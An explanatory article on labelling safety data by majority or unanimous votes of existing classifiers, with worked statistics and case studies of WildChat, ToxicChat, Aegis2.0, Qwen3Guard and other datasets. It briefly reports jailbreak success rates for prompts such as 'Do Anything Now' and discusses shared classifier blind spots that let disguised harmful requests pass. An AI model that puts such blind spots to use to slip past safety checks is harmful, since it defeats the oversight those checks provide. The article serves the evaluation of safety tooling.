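# Using agreement among existing safety classifiers as ground truth

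## What does it mean to label safety data by classifier vote?

Chatbot companies and online platforms catch harmful text and images with *safety classifiers*, automatic systems that mark an item as safe or unsafe. Building and testing a classifier takes many labelled examples. People used to supply most of these labels, but many dataset builders now get them from existing safety classifiers. They run several classifiers on the same items, count the outputs as votes, and treat the result as the correct label.

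Each system whose output counts toward an item's label is a *voter*. The resulting label is a *consensus label* if no person judged that item. An "unsafe" label shows only that a classifier or dataset marked the item unsafe. Whether the item is harmful depends on a *policy*, the written rules for what counts as harm in a given setting.

### Two classifiers on the same conversations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the conversations, and collected about a million of them. They estimated how much of the material was toxic by running two classifiers over it. Detoxify, a free, downloadable model, gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and they set the threshold for a flag at 0.1 after initial experiments. OpenAI Moderation, a hosted service, returns its own flag.

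Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI Moderation flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%, so the share labeled toxic depends on whether a turn needs one flag or two. If those rates hold across the public release of roughly 2.6 million turns, about 177,000 turns are toxic under the one-flag rule but not under the two-flag rule. Zhao and colleagues used the one-flag rule for their headline finding that over 10% of interactions were toxic.

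They also checked by hand some turns that only one classifier had flagged, and judged most of these flags correct. That favours the looser rule, though they don't say how many turns they checked. They report no similar check on turns that both classifiers passed.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two classifiers, with the same threshold, to 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. Detoxify flagged more of the user turns than OpenAI Moderation did (4.1% against 2.9%) but fewer of the chatbot turns (1.6% against 3.2%), so neither classifier is consistently stricter. The same reversal appears in WildChat, where Detoxify flagged 3.91% of chatbot turns and OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.18%. The classifiers also differed on which chatbot's responses they flagged most often. For Detoxify it was Claude (6.4%), though the Claude sample is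 small, at 946 conversations, and for OpenAI Moderation it was Grok (6.3%).

Yan and colleagues do not report how far the flags overlapped, but the two rates set limits if they cover the same turns. At most 2.9% of user turns were flagged by both classifiers, and between 4.1% and 7.0% were flagged by at least one. The comparison between corpora holds up well, since both classifiers flag user turns in ShareChat about half as often as those in WildChat. Classifiers can therefore give different toxicity rates for the same corpus and still rank corpora in the same order.

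### Voting rules

Most voting rules mark an item unsafe if at least *k* of *n* voters flag it. The any-flag rule sets *k* to 1, a majority rule requires flags from more than half the voters, and an all-must-agree rule requires flags from all of them. With two voters, the majority and all-must-agree rules are the same.

"All must agree" can also mean that a builder requires unanimity for any label, safe or unsafe, and leaves split items unlabeled. If the builder also drops the split items from the dataset, this is a *unanimity filter*.

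| Rule | User turns in WildChat marked unsafe | Treatment of split turns |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 10.46% | marked unsafe |
| Majority, or all must agree to flag | 3.73% | marked safe |
| Unanimity filter | 3.73% of all turns, 4.0% of those kept | dropped (about 6.7% of all turns) |

*ProGuard* (2025) relabeled its training data by majority vote of three models. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that required three models to agree both on whether an item was unsafe and on which categories of harm it fell under. The models agreed on 20,133 items, which received consensus labels, and the other 12,327 (38%) went to human experts.

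### Measuring agreement

The two classifiers in WildChat, Detoxify and OpenAI Moderation, agreed on 93.27% of user turns. Both flagged 3.73%, and neither flagged 89.54%. A classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with OpenAI Moderation more often than Detoxify did, on 93.95% of user turns.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

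κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Had the flags in WildChat fallen independently, both classifiers would have flagged 0.0812 × 0.0605 = 0.0049 of the turns and passed 0.9188 × 0.9395 = 0.8632. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8681. So

κ = (0.9327 − 0.8681) / (1 − 0.8681) = 0.0646 / 0.1319 ≈ 0.49.

The classifiers' agreement, measured by kappa, was about halfway between chance and perfect. They flagged the same turn more than seven times as often as they would by chance, so they respond to something in common. Kappa doesn't show whether that is harm or, say, swear words, because classifiers with correlated errors (mistakes on the same items) also agree with one another.

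Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item belongs to one class. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort 6,675 malicious-code prompts into requests for working software and requests for knowledge, with the majority vote deciding each label. All five models agreed on 76.9% of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 95.0%. In four of the eight source collections, more than 99% of prompts were requests for software. A version of kappa for more than two raters was around zero or slightly below on those collections, even though average agreement was 85% to 99%. When almost all labels are the same, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, which leaves almost no agreement beyond chance for kappa to measure. Young and Moody therefore report raw agreement for those collections, which seems sensible for safety data, where unsafe items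 are often rare.

### Measuring correctness

Agreement compares voters with each other, while precision, recall and F1 compare a classifier or a voting rule with the truth. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that are flagged. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

WildChat can illustrate the trade-off under some invented assumptions. Suppose every user turn with two flags was harmful, 80% of turns with one flag were, and no unflagged turns were. About 9.1% of user turns would then be harmful. The any-flag rule would have a precision of 87% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.93. Requiring both flags would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 41% and F1 to 0.58.

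The perfect recall in this example comes entirely from the assumption about unflagged turns. Measuring recall requires finding the harmful items that every voter missed, which can't be identified from the votes.

### Who the voters are

A *guard model* is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that it runs as a separate check, so that a chatbot's safety does not depend only on its own training. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. *TRACE* (2026) lists many others, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

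A *moderation service* is a classifier that a company hosts and others use through an API. Two examples are OpenAI Moderation and Perspective API, which is run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Users of a service see its output but can't control the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that OpenAI can change the model behind its service without changing the name, so a vote collected this year may be impossible to repeat next year.

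Builders can also write instructions for a general language model and count its answer as a vote. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) separates such "prompted" models from guard models when comparing their performance. All five of Young and Moody's voters were prompted general or coding models. One returned no vote on 123 prompts because the company routing the requests blocked them under its content policy. The other four votes were enough to settle those prompts, but a panel can lose a voter on the material it is meant to judge.

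Detoxify is an older, smaller classifier that doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Its training data come from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. Jigsaw also developed Perspective, so a panel that included both classifiers would have two voters with a shared origin.

### What builders do with the labels

The same label can be used to filter data, train a model or score one. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, a single classifier, and found its output used in all three ways. A vote among classifiers can be used in the same ways, and the damage from a wrong label depends on the use.

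When developers filter a language model's training data, they remove flagged text, so each false flag removes good material. Perspective flags African-American English too often, so filtering with it removes that dialect disproportionately, and the resulting model handles it less well. When developers train a new guard model on consensus labels, it also learns the voting classifiers' mistakes, unless something in training happens to correct them.

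Scoring uses the label as the standard for judging a model. Zhao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they measured jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. They counted an attempt as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the chatbot's response. By that measure, the "JailMommy" prompt succeeded 71.16% of the time and "Do Anything Now" 15.83%. Requiring both classifiers to flag a response could have lowered these rates but not raised them. Wrong labels are most misleading in scoring, because a system loses marks for getting a mislabeled item right.

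### Why builders choose votes

The most obvious reason to label by classifier vote is cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) labelled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants and paid $0.083 per human label, against about $0.001 per label from GPT-5.2. At those rates, labelling every user turn in WildChat once would cost around $219,000 with humans and less than $3,000 with GPT-5.2. Both costs would be higher in practice because WildChat's prompts are much longer than TikTok comments. Even three machine labels per turn would cost far less than one human label.

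The cheap labels were also useful. Small classifiers that Hakimi and colleagues trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels did better on a human-labelled test set than those trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. In video moderation, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.91 for a model that cost $28 to run, and every model it tested was far cheaper than human review.

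Scale matters too. At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, free of charge, and no team of annotators could approach that.

Labeling harmful material may also harm the people who read it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company and found that about a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material every day reported more distress and more secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. The survey cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did. Hakimi and colleagues list sparing workers this exposure among the advantages of machine labels.

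Developers use several classifiers rather than one in the hope that when one mislabels an item, the others will outvote it. *ProGuard* supports its majority labels with a human check of 300 of its roughly 87,000 items, which found over 90% agreement. This is reasonable evidence about typical items, but a sample this small provides little evidence about rare or difficult ones.

### Two questions in one vote

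In WildChat, 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI Moderation flagged were sexual. A site for adult fiction might allow a request for an explicit story about two adults, but a homework helper for children would not. Someone has to decide which policy applies before judging whether the request breaks it. *CoPE* (2025) trains its model on the same content with different labels under different policies, so the model can only label the content correctly by using the policy.

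A vote does not separate classifier errors from differences in policy. If Detoxify flags a turn and OpenAI Moderation passes it, one of them may have misapplied a rule they share, or each may be right by its own rule, since safety classifiers differ in the harms they cover. The vote is one to one in either case. Detoxify's model card, *unbiased toxic roberta*, notes that swearing is likely to score as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. That rule is defensible for some forums and poor for others. The manual check in WildChat has the same problem, because a flag is only correct relative to some policy, and Zhao and colleagues do not state one.

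Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which human annotators all apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive labelling, which surveys the annotators' own beliefs. They advise dataset builders to choose one openly. A panel of ready-made classifiers does not clearly do either, because the classifiers follow no common guideline and their differences reflect their makers' design choices more than any population's views.

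Settling the policy first seems to help people agree. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators judged posts from the social network Bluesky against its own categories of harm and reached a kappa of 0.813. These posts differ from WildChat's conversations, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.49 is only suggestive.

Splitting a judgement into separate questions can also show where annotators disagree. Hakimi and colleagues asked their annotators whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration at all, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. The annotators agreed more on the first question, which showed that portrayal was harder to judge. A tally of two flags out of three doesn't show why the third classifier disagreed. It may have misclassified the item, or classified it correctly under a different policy.

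## How have published safety datasets used such votes?

Dataset builders use existing classifiers for very different parts of the labelling. ToxicChat used one classifier to skip easy items, while SafeAtlas-VL took almost all of its labels from automatic voters. Builders usually also report a human check, but it often covered something other than the label the vote produced.

### ToxicChat

In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to label about 10,000 real queries from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, as toxic or non-toxic. Four of the researchers did the labelling themselves, partly because the queries might contain personal information. Only about 7% of the queries were toxic, so most of what they read would have been harmless.

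In a trial, the annotators labelled the same 720 queries and agreed 96.11% of the time. Lin and colleagues then tested moderation services on those queries. No threshold separated toxic from non-toxic queries well, but queries with higher scores were generally more likely to be toxic, so a very low score could still help identify non-toxic ones. The team chose a cutoff of 10^-1.43 (about 0.037) on Perspective API's 0-to-1 scale and labelled every query below it non-toxic without reading it.

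Perspective's scores settled the labels of 4,668 of the first 7,599 queries (61%). Two annotators read each of the remaining queries and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The team also ran GPT-4 over queries marked non-toxic to find toxic ones the annotators had missed, and later labelled another 2,756 queries by hand. Of the 10,166 queries in the final dataset, up to 46% were labelled by Perspective alone.

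In the trial, the cutoff missed 1 of 48 toxic queries. With so few toxic queries, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. If 7.2% of the 7,599 queries were toxic, as in the trial, the unread queries would include about 11 toxic ones at the observed miss rate and about 60 at 11%. Even with 60, nearly 99% of the unread labels would be correct.

However, the errors would be toxic queries to which Perspective gives very low scores, probably including requests in disguised wording, rather than a random sample of toxic queries. Lin and colleagues kept these errors out of their results by scoring models only on queries that people had labelled. Perspective's scores were much better for ruling queries out than for finding toxic ones. At 0.7, the threshold its website recommended, it caught just 2.7% of the toxic queries in the human-labelled set.

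ToxicChat used a single classifier rather than a vote. That classifier could only mark a query non-toxic, so every "toxic" label came from a person.

### Aegis2.0

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used a vote for one part of the labelling that its annotators had not covered. The dataset, built at Nvidia, has 34,248 items: 16,880 standalone prompts and 17,368 prompts with a chatbot's response. Twelve annotators labelled whole conversations, with at least three labels per conversation, and agreed about 74% of the time. The majority label for each conversation also became the label for its prompt.

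The response needed a separate label, because a conversation can be unsafe due to the user's request even if the chatbot safely refused it. Ghosh and colleagues marked the response safe if the annotators had called the conversation safe. If the annotators had called it unsafe, they took a majority vote of three language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B) on whether the response was safe. An unsafe response received every harm category that any of the three models had named.

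The models therefore had a fairly narrow task. People had already found the problematic conversations, so the models mostly had to distinguish refusals from harmful answers. Ghosh and colleagues report that a guard model trained with the voted labels judged responses substantially better than one trained with the conversation-level labels, which were wrong for many refusals. This is good evidence that the vote improved on the conversation-level labels.

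Their choice of voters is harder to defend. They chose the combination of models and instructions whose labels correlated best with those of WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI that they couldn't use directly because of licensing terms. This criterion favors panels that resemble WildGuard, even on items that WildGuard gets wrong. Two of the three voters also come from Mistral AI, and together they can outvote the third, Gemma.

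### Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline in which all the named voting models belong to the same family as the guard model they helped to train. The Qwen team's 1.19 million training items included human-annotated and synthetic ones. Several versions of Qwen, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, labelled the items that had no label. The team combined their outputs by vote, using a small set of hand-labelled items as a reference.

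On a human-labelled validation set, the combined labels had an F1 above 0.9. If precision and recall were both exactly 0.9, one "unsafe" label in ten would be wrong and the vote would miss one harmful item in ten. That is a respectable result for automatic labelling, but a dataset of this size could still contain many errors.

The team then revised the labels twice. It first added a "controversial" class for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. To find such content, it:

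1. split the training data into two halves;
2. trained a strict and a loose guard model on each half, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples;
3. used each pair of models to label the half that they had not trained on;
4. marked an item controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on a detail needed to repeat this procedure. It says that extra safe examples made a model more permissive, but then describes the strict models as the ones trained with extra safe examples, so one of the two statements must be reversed.

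For the second revision, the team split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The report says this reduced annotation errors but doesn't give a rate. The F1 above 0.9 is for the labels from the original vote, not the final ones.

The procedure for finding controversial items also doesn't quite match the definition. It finds items near the boundary between safe and unsafe for Qwen models trained on the same data. Reasonable policies will differ on some of these, but the models could also disagree about a harmless request that is oddly worded. And if both models passed a frank question about sex that a clinic would allow and a primary school would not, it would keep the label "safe" even though it fits the definition of controversial.

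### SafeAtlas-VL

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreements and turned them into labels. Their dataset has about 1.5 million training items: 228,727 images alone, 528,916 images with a user's request, and 745,641 images with a request and a chatbot's response.

For the images alone, the team used a unanimity filter. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, each gave an image a safety label and a harm category, and the team discarded the image if the models' answers conflicted.

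Three guard models labelled the requests and responses. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 used the labels "safe" and "unsafe", while Qwen3Guard could also use "controversial". This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations of votes.

Wang and colleagues report that the three often disagreed about the same item. Some of this disagreement arises because Qwen3Guard reads only text. If a user shows a photograph of a weapon and asks "How do I make this?", Qwen3Guard receives only the question.

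The team did not want a majority vote to hide these disagreements, so it estimated how often each pattern went with unsafe content. It ran the three models on validation data from two existing datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and calculated

unsafe rate of a pattern = items with that pattern labelled unsafe / all items with that pattern.

It then grouped the patterns into five levels. The two unanimous patterns became the lowest and highest levels, and it divided the ten mixed patterns among the middle three by their unsafe rates and the direction of the votes.

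| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core (all three voted safe) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all three voted unsafe) | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Items in the middle level are about as likely to be unsafe as safe, but a binary label set by majority vote would not distinguish them from unanimous items. The unanimous levels also contain errors, at least by the reference labels, since about one in fifteen responses that all three models passed was labelled unsafe.

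It is unclear where those reference labels come from. Wang and colleagues describe them as the two datasets' own binary annotations, but in a table comparing datasets they list both as containing only unsafe requests. If that were so, every pattern would have an unsafe rate of 100%, but the lowest level has a rate of 2.7%. Some of the labels must therefore come from somewhere else, which makes it hard to say how far the percentages reflect human judgement.

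Models trained on only the two extreme levels had an average F1 of about 68% across eleven tests. Training on all five levels, including the disputed items, raised the average to about 78%. Part of the gain may come from having more data, but the result is evidence against discarding every item on which voters disagree.

The team also ran three human checks, which measured different things. In the largest, reviewers examined 1,500 images, each with one request and one response, and judged 94.3% of the 4,500 items correct. They checked whether the items fitted their harm category, whether the request related to the image and whether the response addressed the request, but they did not check the five safety levels. The team used this review to correct its procedure before the final round of construction, so the figure may not describe the finished dataset.

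For the second check, three annotators compared pairs of items and said which was riskier, or that the two were equal. When the dataset put the items on different levels, the annotators either agreed with its order or called the items equal 89.2% of the time. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would score 67%. Without the ties, the annotators picked the item with the higher label in 71.0% of pairs. This figure was 61.8% when the levels were adjacent and 80.2% when they were further apart.

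The remaining check, which is the most direct test of the labels, compared them with human judgement. Five annotators each rated 600 items on the five-level scale, and the team took the most common rating as the human label. The dataset's label matched it exactly for 52.5% of items and was within one level for 83.8%. Random guessing would match exactly about 20% of the time. A third of the items were images, whose labels came from the OpenAI models rather than the vote patterns. The labels clearly carry information about risk, but about one in six was at least two levels away from the human label, a much less favourable result than the 94.3% figure suggests.

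### Votes on only part of the data

Other dataset builders have combined votes with labels from older datasets or from people. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *Omni-UBench*, a set of 183,977 text, image, audio and video items from 37 sources, to test guard models that handle all four. For most sources, they translated the existing labels into their own taxonomy. Where labels were missing, conflicting or too broad, they used several language models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Max, to assign new ones.

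The table compares this dataset with ProGuard's training data and with GuardZoo, the benchmark from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*.

| Dataset | What the models voted on | Rule | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProGuard* | The harm category of unsafe items | Two of three must agree; other items dropped | Checked 300 items, with over 90% agreement |
| GuardZoo | Safe or unsafe, and the harm categories | All three must agree on both | Decided the 12,327 disputed items |
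| Omni-UBench | The labels that could not be carried over | Most votes, with a minimum such as two of four | Inspected the sources and corrected items with low agreement |

In ProGuard, three models voted only on each item's category, while the safe and unsafe labels came from the source datasets. At least two of the models agreed on about 93% of items. That agreement is informative because the taxonomy has 28 subcategories; with only two possible answers, at least two of three voters would always agree. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.7. The 300-item human check is better evidence that the answers were right than these figures, which *ProGuard* treats as confirmation that voting is highly effective.

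GuardZoo's three voters, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were chosen from different companies to reduce the influence of any one company's safety training. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* warns that language models can be inconsistent on borderline cases, which is a good reason to send disputed items to people. This focuses human time on items where the models disagree, but it cannot correct an item that all three get wrong.

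Omni-UBench's rule is less clear. Wang, Chen and colleagues accept a label only if its votes exceed a threshold, and give "2 out of 4" as an example. This could mean that a label needs more than two votes, which is a majority, or that two are enough, in which case a two-two split would produce two valid labels. The team also revised the models' instructions until the outputs were satisfactorily consistent with human labels, which should have improved the labels under either rule.

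Larger panels do not necessarily have more varied voters. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) takes its labels from a majority vote among seven classifiers, of which three run on Meta models, three on Anthropic models and one on an OpenAI model. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.232 on the full training data but 0.805 on a "high-confidence" subset. The paper takes the increase as a sign of effective filtering. But if "high-confidence" means that the classifiers agreed, choosing the subset this way would raise kappa even if many of the labels were wrong.

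### How the origin of labels gets lost

Later users of a dataset often describe its labels in a word or two, and can get them wrong. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on WildGuardTrain, WildGuard's training set. They describe the set's labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals as human-annotated, but Ghosh and colleagues mark it as not human-labelled in a table comparing safety datasets.

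Ghosh and colleagues are right. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, built the training set from 86,759 items, and its labels came from three places:

- **Synthetic material (75,380 items).** GPT-4 either labelled these items or generated them to fit an intended label.
- **Real user prompts (1,888 items).** OpenAI Moderation supplied the labels.
- **Prompts from existing safety datasets (9,491 items).** GPT-4 supplied the labels.

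Each of these labels depended on a single company's models, without a vote. The confusion may arise because Rao and colleagues call the last group of prompts "annotator-written", which describes who wrote them, not who labelled them. People did label the separate test set, WildGuardTest, with three annotators judging each item.

Rao and colleagues also audited the training labels by collecting human labels for 500 items and comparing the annotators' majority answer with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 92% of prompt labels, 95% of refusal labels and 82% of response labels. If the last figure holds for all 35,642 synthetic prompts with matched responses, people would dispute about 6,400 of the response labels. GPT-4 would not necessarily be wrong each time, since annotators also disagreed with one another about which responses were harmful (Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 in the test set). Still, GLiGuard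 learned from many labels that people would have disputed, and its documentation presents them as human judgements.

The table in *AEGIS2.0* marks ToxicChat's training set as human-labelled, although Perspective determined thousands of ToxicChat's labels without anyone reading the queries. It also marks Aegis2.0 itself as human-labelled, although language models determined many of the response labels. Some Aegis2.0 items may have had no human label at all. Ghosh and colleagues report 86,736 annotations, which, at three or more per annotated item, could cover at most 28,912 of their 34,248 items. The remaining 5,336 are close in number to the 5,200 refusals that they generated with Gemma-2-27B, so annotators probably did not label those refusals.

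People labelled whether each ordinary conversation in this dataset was unsafe, and models labelled whether the response was to blame. A yes-or-no column for human labelling can't describe this split, because someone could reasonably call most of the labels human when training a prompt classifier but not when training a response classifier.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* describes its GuardZoo dataset as "human-annotated", but people decided only 38% of the labels. GuardZoo does at least have new labels for the items it took from other datasets, including 9,219 from Aegis2.0, 6,939 from WildGuard's data and 4,984 from ToxicChat.

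*ProGuard* took some of its text from Aegis2.0 and kept the existing safe and unsafe labels. A response label in ProGuard's data may therefore come from three language models that Ghosh and colleagues chose because they resembled WildGuard, which was trained mainly on GPT-4's labels. A plain "safe" or "unsafe" label doesn't show this history. SafeAtlas-VL avoids part of the problem by storing all three guard models' answers with each request and response, so later users can see how each model voted.

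## How much evidence does a unanimous vote provide?

A unanimous vote is strong evidence if the voters make mistakes independently, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same ones. This matters for datasets such as GuardZoo, which took most of its labels from unanimous votes. In studies of tasks other than safety, panels of nine to 21 voters provided about as much information as two or three independent votes. At least one of those panels was still more accurate than any of its members.

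### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. For *n* voters that probability is

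P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

If three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of nine such voters is right 98.0% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

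A unanimous vote is better evidence than a bare majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous panel of *K* independent voters is right as

1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)ᴷ),

where *q* = 1 − *p* is each voter's error rate. For three voters at 80%, this is 98.5%. But unanimity also becomes rare as an independent panel grows. If 20 independent voters are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet all 20 agree on only about 12% of items. A unanimity filter would throw away the other 88%, nearly all of which the majority had labelled correctly.

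The independence assumption is hard to satisfy, even for classifiers that run separately and never see each other's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes can link votes even when no voter influences another. For jurors, a common cause might be a convincing witness who is lying. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the witness probably misled the others too. For classifiers, it might be mislabeled training examples that several of them learned from, or a style of disguised request that appeared in none of their training data.

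### A shared blind spot

Suppose that a set of 10,000 items contains 1,000 harmful items and 9,000 benign ones, and that three voters each miss 20% of the harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of the benign ones.

If the errors are independent, all three voters miss a given harmful item with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so they unanimously label 8 of the 1,000 harmful items safe. All three pass a given benign item with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so they also unanimously label 7,716 benign items safe. Of the 7,724 items unanimously labeled safe, 8 are harmful, or about 0.1%.

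Now suppose that half of each voter's misses fall on a blind spot, a set of harmful items that all three voters miss. Each voter's own error rates stay the same, but the result changes:

1. The blind spot holds 10% of the harmful items, or 100, and all three voters pass every one of them.
2. Each voter also misses 100 of the other 900 harmful items, a rate of one in nine.
3. If these other misses are independent, all three voters miss the same item with probability (1/9)³ ≈ 0.0014, which adds about one more item.
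4. The voters therefore unanimously pass about 101 harmful items (10%), along with the same 7,716 benign ones.
5. Of these 7,817 unanimously "safe" items, about 1.3% are harmful.

The blind spot makes a unanimous "safe" label about 12 times as likely to be wrong, and a dataset builder could easily miss it. Testing each voter separately would give the same error rates with or without the blind spot, and the number of unanimous "safe" votes rises only from 7,724 to 7,817. To detect the blind spot, the builder needs harmful items found without relying on these voters.

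Adding voters of the same kind does not solve it either. The table extends the example to other panel sizes.

| Voters | Harmful share of unanimously "safe" items, independent errors | Same, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 1.4% |
| 10 | less than 0.00001% | 1.8% |

When the voters share a blind spot, almost all of the improvement comes from the second voter. Larger panels do slightly worse because each new voter wrongly flags some benign items, which removes them from the unanimous group, while all the blind-spot items stay in it.

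Shared errors can degrade unanimous "unsafe" labels even more, because benign items are so common. With independent errors, all three voters would flag 512 harmful items and about one benign item. Suppose instead that the voters have the blind spot and that half of each voter's false flags also fall on the same benign items, perhaps ones that contain swearing. All three would then flag about 632 harmful items and 225 benign ones, so 26% of the unanimous "unsafe" labels would be wrong. A single voter's "unsafe" labels would be wrong 36% of the time, so adding two voters would remove fairly little of the error.

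Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that shared evidence limits how accurate a majority vote can be. In their model, each juror interprets the evidence independently and is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. Even a unanimous vote by an enormous jury may therefore not establish guilt, depending on how much doubt the court accepts.

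The worked example has the same limit. Even if the voters made no errors outside the blind spot, they would unanimously pass 100 harmful and 9,000 benign items, so 1.1% of the unanimous "safe" labels would be wrong.

For classifiers, the shared evidence is whatever part of the item they receive. If three text-only classifiers receive a question without the photograph it refers to, the panel needs the photograph, and adding a fourth text-only classifier or a person who sees only the text will not help. If the classifiers miss a harm because of their training, the harm may still be obvious in the text, and a voter with a different background, such as a human reader, could catch it.

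### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* expresses the overlap in errors as a single figure. For *k* voters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of *r*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

To calculate *r*, a researcher needs items with known answers. For each voter, the researcher records a 1 where the voter is wrong and a 0 where it is right, then calculates the correlation between each pair of voters' records and averages these correlations. The effective number of voters is *k* when *r* is 0, and falls to 1 when *r* is 1 because the additional voters only repeat the first.

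The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble each other. If each voter's error record has variance *s*², the average of *k* such records has variance (*s*²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), while the average of *m* independent records has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.4 never counts as more than 2.5 independent votes.

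In the blind-spot example, two voters both miss a harmful item 11.1% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their misses is (0.111 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.44. On harmful items, the three voters are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.6 independent votes.

The effective number does not measure a panel's accuracy, and it can make unanimous votes look safer than they are. Ten voters with the same blind spot would be worth about 2.0 votes. All ten would miss the same 10% of harmful items, while two independent voters with the same error rate would miss only 4% in common. The formula uses only the average overlap between pairs, which does not show whether the whole panel fails on the same items.

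### Nine language models on textual inference

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of a panel's effective votes. Kohli tested nine language models from seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek) on three datasets of textual inference, not safety. In MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations.

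Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the correct answer. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot responses. RewardBench has its own answer key.

To predict how an independent panel would perform, Kohli simulated nine voters with the same error patterns as the real models at each level of item difficulty. The simulation drew each vote separately, so if the real panel did worse than the simulated one, its errors overlapped more than difficulty alone could explain.

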